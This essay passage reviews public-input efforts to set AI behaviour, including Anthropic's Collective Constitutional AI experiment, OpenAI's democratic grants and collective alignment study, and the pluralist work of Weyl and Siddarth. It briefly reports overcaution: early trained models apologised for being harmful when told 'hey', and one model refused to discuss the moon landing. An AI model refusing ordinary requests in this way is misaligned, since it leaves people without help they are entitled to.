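Anthropic trained two models the size of Claude Instant, its smaller model at the time. The "public" model used the public constitution and the "standard" model used Anthropic's. Everything else was the same, including the data, settings and random seeds. Early versions were so cautious that they answered "hey" with an apology for being inappropriate and harmful, so Anthropic had to reduce the weight it gave to harmlessness. Anthropic later said that training both models on the same prompts was probably a mistake, because some of the public's principles had little to do with those prompts. As a result, the models may have differed less than the two constitutions did.

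Huang and colleagues compared the models with each other and with the released version of Claude Instant. Raters also chatted with two models at once and chose the better response. The researchers converted those choices into Elo ratings, a scale used in chess.

| Measure | Public model | Standard model | Claude Instant 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language and knowledge (MMLU), % correct | 72.3 | 72.4 | 73.2 |
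| School mathematics (GSM8K), % correct | 85.6 | 85.2 | 86.4 |
| Helpfulness, Elo | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 | 0.0 |
| Harmlessness, Elo | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 | 0.0 |

The public constitution did not make the model less capable, but its effect on harmlessness is less clear. Huang and colleagues describe the 22-point gap as barely significant, but they label the score "harmfulness" in one place and "harmlessness" in another, then interpret it as a difference in helpfulness. Anthropic had earlier reported no significant difference, and its policy memo *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023) described the models as equally helpful and harmless. If the score does measure harmlessness, the standard model was slightly better, since a 22-point gap means raters would prefer it about 53% of the time.

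The clearest difference was in social bias. Huang and colleagues measured it with BBQ, a test that asks questions about people without giving enough information to answer them and checks whether the model falls back on stereotypes. The public model was less biased in all nine categories, including gender and race, and the improvements were especially large for disability and physical appearance. The improvement on disability fits the public's emphasis on accessibility. Anthropic called the overall difference "clear but small".

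Another possible explanation is that the public model improved partly by becoming less likely to commit to an answer. It also declined to give opinions more often, and on many BBQ questions the unbiased answer is that nobody can tell. Improvement of this kind would still be a benefit of the public's emphasis on objectivity, but a narrower one than a general reduction in prejudice. Anthropic trained only one model on each constitution, so it is also hard to know how much the scores would vary if it repeated the training.

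The researchers compared the models' answers to political survey questions with those of Americans from "very conservative" to "very liberal". Both models' answers were slightly closer to those of liberals, and the public constitution did not change this. The public model's answers were two to three percentage points less similar to every group's than the standard model's were, probably because it declined to answer more often. But it was more willing to answer controversial questions that evidence could settle. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained at length why scientists consider the landing real, while the standard model refused to answer. Two of the researchers had designed such prompts to bring out differences, so the examples don't show how often the models would differ in ordinary use.

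None of these tests measured whether the public model followed its constitution. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this, along with their small American sample and many judgment calls. To help address the judgment calls, they published the votes and code so that others could try different choices, and had two or three people separately merge and split statements. They also say they don't want to claim too strongly that the participants represent the will of the US public. In *CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI*, the Collective Intelligence Project called the experiment a success but valued the process more than the model.

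That process still depended heavily on the company. Anthropic doubted that even its own team could have trained the models without close help from the people who invented Constitutional AI. A community that wanted its own model would have needed a lab's cooperation. Huang and colleagues also warn that work on model behavior could distract from public input into how AI companies make decisions, which was the subject of CIP's second remedy and which the experiment did not address.

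### The effect on Claude

Anthropic did not release the public model as a product. However, in its documentation for the Claude 3 models, released in March 2024, it reported adding a principle from Collective Constitutional AI that encouraged respect for disability rights. Anthropic did not acknowledge any comparable effect on Claude from the rest of the public constitution.

Anthropic has since replaced its list of principles with *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), a much longer description of the character and values it wants Claude to have. The acknowledgments credit Anthropic's staff, external reviewers and several Claude models, but mention no public assembly. The outside contributors included experts in law, psychology and philosophy, according to ITPro's *What Anthropic's constitution changes mean for the future of Claude*. In the version on its website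 in late November 2026, Anthropic calls the document the "final authority" on its vision for Claude. Outsiders can read and comment on it, but there is no sign that a public vote decided any of it.

### OpenAI's grant program

OpenAI tried a broader approach alongside the CIP assembly. In May 2023 it offered ten grants of $100,000 each for experiments in democratic decisions about how AI should behave, and received nearly 1,000 applications. Each winning team had to build a prototype and involve at least 500 participants, but OpenAI said the results would not bind it. OpenAI's list of projects includes one on African creative work and another in which vTaiwan and the think tank Chatham House adapted the Taiwanese process to AI.

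OpenAI reported on the program in January 2024. Many teams found that participants' opinions changed often, sometimes from one day to the next. A single round of voting, like those CIP ran with OpenAI and Anthropic, could miss these changes. Some teams also found that people recruited online were more optimistic about AI than others. This is a particular concern for the Anthropic experiment, which recruited online and then screened out people who had not been following the subject.

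Another team found that every session included a few people who strongly opposed any limits on the questions an AI assistant may answer. Majority voting overruled them. Polis's scoring would have given their objections more weight only if the software had identified them as a separate opinion group.

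## How pluralists received the labs' efforts, and what followed, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI announced its grants on May 25, 2023, the same day Taiwan's digital ministry officially joined CIP's alignment assemblies. Weyl called the grants "exciting and important" for the Plurality community, and his research group at Microsoft lists OpenAI's announcement among its own news.

Pluralists had reasons to be pleased with OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023). It states that no single individual, company or country should dictate how AI behaves. It names RadicalxChange and Polis among nine sources of inspiration and describes CIP as a partner. Its acknowledgments include Siddarth and Huang but not Weyl.

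Tang was more directly involved than Weyl. According to the Ministry of Digital Affairs (2023), Tang had started the assemblies project with CIP that March, and the ministry hoped the results would inform policymakers while the cabinet drafted a law on AI. Tang later described a process that combined Polis with face-to-face discussions in Taipei and Tainan and produced a "constitutional document". The ministry also kept some distance from the labs. Tang said it used local systems instead of cloud services like OpenAI's for personal data and confidential drafts.

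Siddarth and Huang also had doubts. They told TIME that society needs new governance techniques, but not if those techniques only strengthen the companies amassing wealth and power. *Democratising AI*, which Siddarth wrote with Seger, Ovadya and others, distinguishes four meanings of the phrase and notes that their goals sometimes conflict. For example, a company can claim to be democratizing AI by giving more people access to its models, without sharing any decisions.

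OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had a different idea of democracy from the pluralists'. *Inside OpenAI's Plan to Make AI More 'Democratic'* (Perrigo, 2024) quotes him as saying in November 2023 that "AI can just chat with everybody and get their actual preferences." That would treat preferences as something each person already has, while pluralists put more weight on what people work out together.

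### Consistency with the 2021 paper

Eighteen months before the grants, Weyl and Siddarth had co-authored a paper that likened OpenAI's mission to central planning. Weyl does not appear to have explained publicly how the welcome fits that comparison. Siddarth gave a practical reason for working with the labs, telling Democracy Technologies that companies were already making consequential decisions, so "we need to start with where the decisions are being made". CIP took no money from the developers and kept editorial control of the consultations.

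The paper offers some support for this. Participation was one of its commitments, and its abstract praises the Taiwanese program from which CIP borrowed Polis. The paper also described governance work as valuable while the dominant program remained powerful, as it still was in 2023.

But in the abstract, Siddarth and colleagues also ask researchers and funders to "redirect focus from centralized autonomous general intelligence". OpenAI kept that goal and presented its grants as a step toward democratic oversight of AGI and eventually "superintelligence". It limited the grants to questions about model behavior, which it could test by changing a model, and acknowledged that this left out AI's economic impact and the distribution of its benefits. A grant winner could ask the public whether a chatbot should give medical advice, but not whether OpenAI should try to automate most work. This restriction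 fits the 2021 paper's warning about lending legitimacy to the dominant program.

The partnerships are easier to defend as a first step than as a finished model. Siddarth said the early assemblies were meant to show "that it can be done", and she hoped companies would eventually be required to hold them. Until then, a lab could choose the question and was free to ignore the assembly's conclusions.

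### Power over the companies

In 2024 both Weyl and Siddarth wrote about who controls AI as well as how it should behave. Weyl and Danielle Allen, a co-author of the 2021 paper, published *The Real Dangers of Generative AI*, which describes two threats. In "collapse", models spread deception on a new scale and undermine the foundations of democracy. In "singularity", the cost of building models and the race to build them concentrate power that nobody can hold to account. The Journal of Democracy summarizes their conclusion as a need for "new ways of governing". Public input to a chatbot's principles could be part of that, but it does little about the second threat if the company still owns the model and decides which principles to use.

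Weyl, Tang and a community of contributors published the book *Plurality* in 2024. It is one of several works on whether AI could help repair the democratic institutions it threatens.

The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) set out its program in *A Roadmap to Democratic AI*. The roadmap defines democracy as more than public input or elections, and says democratic institutions should also act on information from many places, provide public goods, and protect people's freedom and wellbeing. CIP says it left out stronger labor movements and the social safety net because it is mainly a research and development lab. Those omissions matter to readers of "How AI Fails Us", where the loss of workers' income and power was a central complaint.

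That October, CIP returned to the second remedy in its whitepaper, which was to change the institutions that build technology. *Shared Code* argues that whether AI benefits people broadly depends partly on how its developers are structured and governed. According to the Civic Tech Field Guide, CIP recommends that companies experiment with giving decision-making authority to stakeholders at all levels. The media scholar Nathan Schneider joined CIP for this work. In *Democratizing AI*, he praises the projects with OpenAI and Anthropic and describes the new aim as "bringing democracy into companies themselves". Companies would adopt these options voluntarily, so the options face the same difficulty as the assemblies.

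The clearest link between Weyl and CIP's own research is *Beyond Public and Private*, also from 2024. Siddarth, Weyl and Matthew Prewitt of RadicalxChange wrote the paper, and CIP published it. It discusses "supermodularity", the tendency of some efforts to be worth more together than separately. The paper concerns how to provide shared goods in general, so it does not show that Weyl took part in the lab experiments.

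### Two outside tests

Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, reviewed attempts to use large language models (LLMs) in collective decisions. They included Collective Constitutional AI and vTaiwan's project for OpenAI. They set aside the charge that technology companies fund such work for show, and asked whether it serves six democratic values:

- equality between citizens
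- authorization, or citizens' control over those who act for them
- participation in political life
- conciliation between competing interests
- transformation of people's views through contact with others
- collective intelligence, meaning better decisions from pooled knowledge

Lazar and Manuali found that LLMs could help governments digest large numbers of public comments, though the models sometimes changed a comment's meaning or missed rare but important comments. That evidence dates from 2024 or earlier, and the models have improved greatly since. Lazar and Manuali's other objections depend less on accuracy. A minority that dislikes a compromise written by an LLM cannot inspect the reasoning as it could check a vote count, so it has less reason to accept the result. An LLM that votes on someone's behalf, based on their survey answers, also removes the chance that they will change their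 mind after talking to an opponent.

Most of this does not apply to the Anthropic experiment, where people cast their own votes and a published formula ranked the statements. But Lazar and Manuali also argue that consensus comes easily when people discuss matters that barely affect them, in conditions resembling a jury's. That adds to the doubts about whether the experiment overcame political division. Lazar and Manuali see little harm in letting the public help design chatbots, but don't expect it to teach us much about democracy in general.

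The other test is how much authority an organization has given to a democratic process. Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, rank decisions by this measure on a scale from L0 to L5. They apply the first four levels to Collective Constitutional AI. The last two rows of the table extend their definitions to the same case.

| Level | Role of the democratic process | What it would mean for Anthropic's constitution |
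|---|---|---|
| L0 | None | Anthropic writes the principles alone |
| L1 | Informs the decision | Anthropic uses the public's principles as it sees fit |
| L2 | Produces a decision that stands unless the organization follows set rules to change or veto it | Anthropic fixes its rules for editing and rejecting principles in advance |
| L3 | Makes a binding decision | Anthropic commits in advance to adopting the result |
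| L4 | Starts automatically under set conditions | Each major new model, for instance, triggers a binding vote |
| L5 | Also governs how and when such processes happen | The public's institutions can change the voting system itself |

Ovadya and colleagues conclude that the experiment "arguably" moved Anthropic from L0 to L1. That seems fair, since Anthropic alone decided which principles to use in a released model. CIP's risk assembly with OpenAI was also L1, because OpenAI promised to listen and reply.

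A higher level is not always better. Ovadya and colleagues warn that an organization could bind itself to a poor decision if the process is unrepresentative or leaves participants uninformed. The Anthropic experiment was open to both criticisms because of its screening questions and the lack of discussion on Polis. Committing to adopt its results would have given the public more power but also made those weaknesses matter more.

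CIP does not appear to have answered either paper directly. Weyl, Lazar and Manuali all gave Ovadya and colleagues feedback on earlier drafts, so there was some exchange between pluralists and their critics.

### "Prosocial Media"

Lazar and Manuali thought LLMs would be more useful in everyday public discussion than in formal decisions, for instance by helping people filter what they see online. Weyl and Siddarth's next joint paper, *Prosocial Media*, was about that kind of use. In it, they and four colleagues, including Tang, propose a new design for social media (Weyl, Thorburn et al., 2025). They argue that platforms use data about people's social ties to choose posts but hide the social context from readers, who can easily mistake a small group's view for one that almost everyone shares.

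Under the proposal, platforms would promote two kinds of posts. "Bridging" posts win acceptance across the main divisions within a community. "Balancing" posts represent one side of a division, and the platform links them to posts from other sides. The distinction comes partly from the Hutchins Commission, an American inquiry into the press that reported in 1947 and separated shared news from divisive opinion. Labels such as "Americans agree on" or "Americans are debating" would identify each kind. Because people belong to many communities, the same post might be bridging among Republicans and divisive among Americans as a whole.

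For each community, the software would multiply how interesting a post is by its bridging score or its association with one side, whichever is higher. It would then add up the post's scores across a user's communities, giving more weight to communities that matter more to the user and to those that pay for prominence. The total would also include a similar score for the individual user. The post's share of the user's feed would be its total divided by the total for all posts.

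Suppose a woman cares equally about her city and her church. One post scores 0.6 in the city and 0 in the church, and another scores the reverse. If we ignore her individual score and all other posts, each of the two posts gets half her attention. If the church pays to double its weight, the post it favors counts for 1.2 against 0.6 and gets two-thirds of her attention.

Communities would pay for each view of the content they sponsor. Users could also pay to give their individual score more weight, or accept personalized advertising instead. Advertisers could reach a whole community if its representatives agreed. The money would go to the platform and the people who made the posts. To join, a community would have to be identifiable in the platform's data, find a representative the platform considers legitimate, and persuade enough of its members to opt in. For a city, that representative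 would probably be the local government's communications office.

This gives richer communities more influence over what their members see. Weyl and colleagues want platforms to support groups that can't yet pay because they may become customers later, but that is a weak incentive to help people who will probably stay poor. The platform would also choose who speaks for a community, at least at first, though members could replace a representative by a large enough vote. A government that ran its country's account could pay to promote whatever the software classed as national agreement.

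The proposal combines several of its authors' older ideas. It extends the logic of Polis from one conversation to many overlapping communities, though it calls Polis's scoring rule "largely ad hoc". Communities could bargain with AI developers over their members' data, as Weyl had long proposed. LLMs would summarize debates and help find agreement, but communities would set the standards.

The paper is also where Weyl and Siddarth come closest to a joint verdict on Collective Constitutional AI. They and their co-authors say the experiment hints at what AI could do for collective intelligence, but was limited because it relied on social media designed to maximize engagement. This explanation is unconvincing because Polis, the platform it used, isn't designed to do that. Anthropic's control over the result was a more important limit.

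Weyl and colleagues call the whole system "speculative and untested". They suggest starting small, perhaps with a company trying the ranking on its employees' feeds or a political platform testing the labels. The platform could then check whether people get better at judging what others think. They acknowledge that one author works for Microsoft, which owns LinkedIn, an obvious place for the workplace version. They also warn that stronger communities can serve bad ends. In Weimar Germany, the Nazi party tended to consolidate power fastest in regions with more social capital.

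### OpenAI's second round

OpenAI created an internal team in early 2024 to apply what it had learned from the grants. By February 2025 it was running pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed model behavior and proposed rules. That August it published a fuller study, *Collective alignment* (2025). The study compares the views of about 1,000 people in 19 countries with the Model Spec, the document that describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave. About a third of the participants lived in the United States, and all had to read English. The acknowledgments name neither Siddarth nor Weyl.

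Each participant saw between 5 and 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained the choices. They did this without reading the Spec. OpenAI then had one of its models, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same answers according to the Spec. The participants' rankings agreed with the model's about 80% of the time. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

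The 80% figure measures agreement with GPT-5's reading of the Spec. OpenAI acknowledges that the model's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced that reading, so the figure may overstate how well the written rules match public opinion.

Researchers and an automated system turned the disagreements into proposed changes. OpenAI adopted some, deferred others and rejected the rest on principle or for practical reasons. This went further than OpenAI's reply to CIP's risk assembly in 2023. But OpenAI still made every decision and did not check the final wording with participants, so the exercise remained at L1. It also came closer to Altman's idea of collecting preferences than to the pluralists' idea of forming them together, because participants judged the answers without discussing them or weighing one principle against another.

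OpenAI says in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it is still investing in collective alignment, to help "keep humanity in control" of how people use and shape AI.

### Where Weyl and Siddarth stand now

Weyl has continued to connect AI with social media. ACM's *Glen Weyl* (2025) announces a conference talk on "Fostering Social Self-Consciousness in Social Media Platforms and 'AI'" and recommends the paper "Prosocial Media," which uses "social self-consciousness" to mean people's awareness of the communities they belong to. Weyl has another indirect tie to Siddarth's organization, CIP, through GETTING-Plurality, a Harvard research network that he advises and that the Taiwanese ministry listed as a CIP partner in 2023.

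Siddarth has widened CIP's consultations beyond the United States through its Global Dialogues, which ask people around the world what they want from AI. CIP has published an index of the 2025 results. In the talk *AI + Democracy* that December, Siddarth (2025) described research across 70 countries on relationships between people and AI. Of the respondents, 43% would use AI for emotional support and 25% accepted romantic relationships with it. Religious people were much more opposed. Siddarth concluded that different places may need different policies, whereas the Anthropic experiment was designed to find one set of principles that most Americans could accept.

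She still argues, as the 2021 paper did, that central planners can't gather all the information they need. She gives the example of India, which restricts prenatal ultrasound to prevent the abortion of girls. Language models have made the restrictions easier to evade, she says, and developers who test their models in only a few places don't notice. CIP is working with Indian civil society groups so that people there can evaluate models themselves.

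Siddarth has become more doubtful that public input, the method that made CIP known, can constrain power. She told the same audience that it helps to reconcile values and gather information, but is "not that helpful for constraints on power", because the people consulted often have no leverage. She said CIP's projects were voluntary and placed no inherent limit on anyone. This is close to what Ovadya and colleagues mean by L1.

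Siddarth now wants more work on personal AI agents that would help people choose between services, negotiate and leave when they are dissatisfied. People could quickly check what their agents had done, which matters because, in her experience, most people don't enjoy participating. An agent that helps people switch companies could give them some leverage that a survey doesn't. It would be less useful where there is no good alternative, and people would need to trust whoever built the agent. Lazar and Manuali's objection also applies if agents move from markets into politics, since people who leave the arguing to software have fewer chances to change one another's minds.
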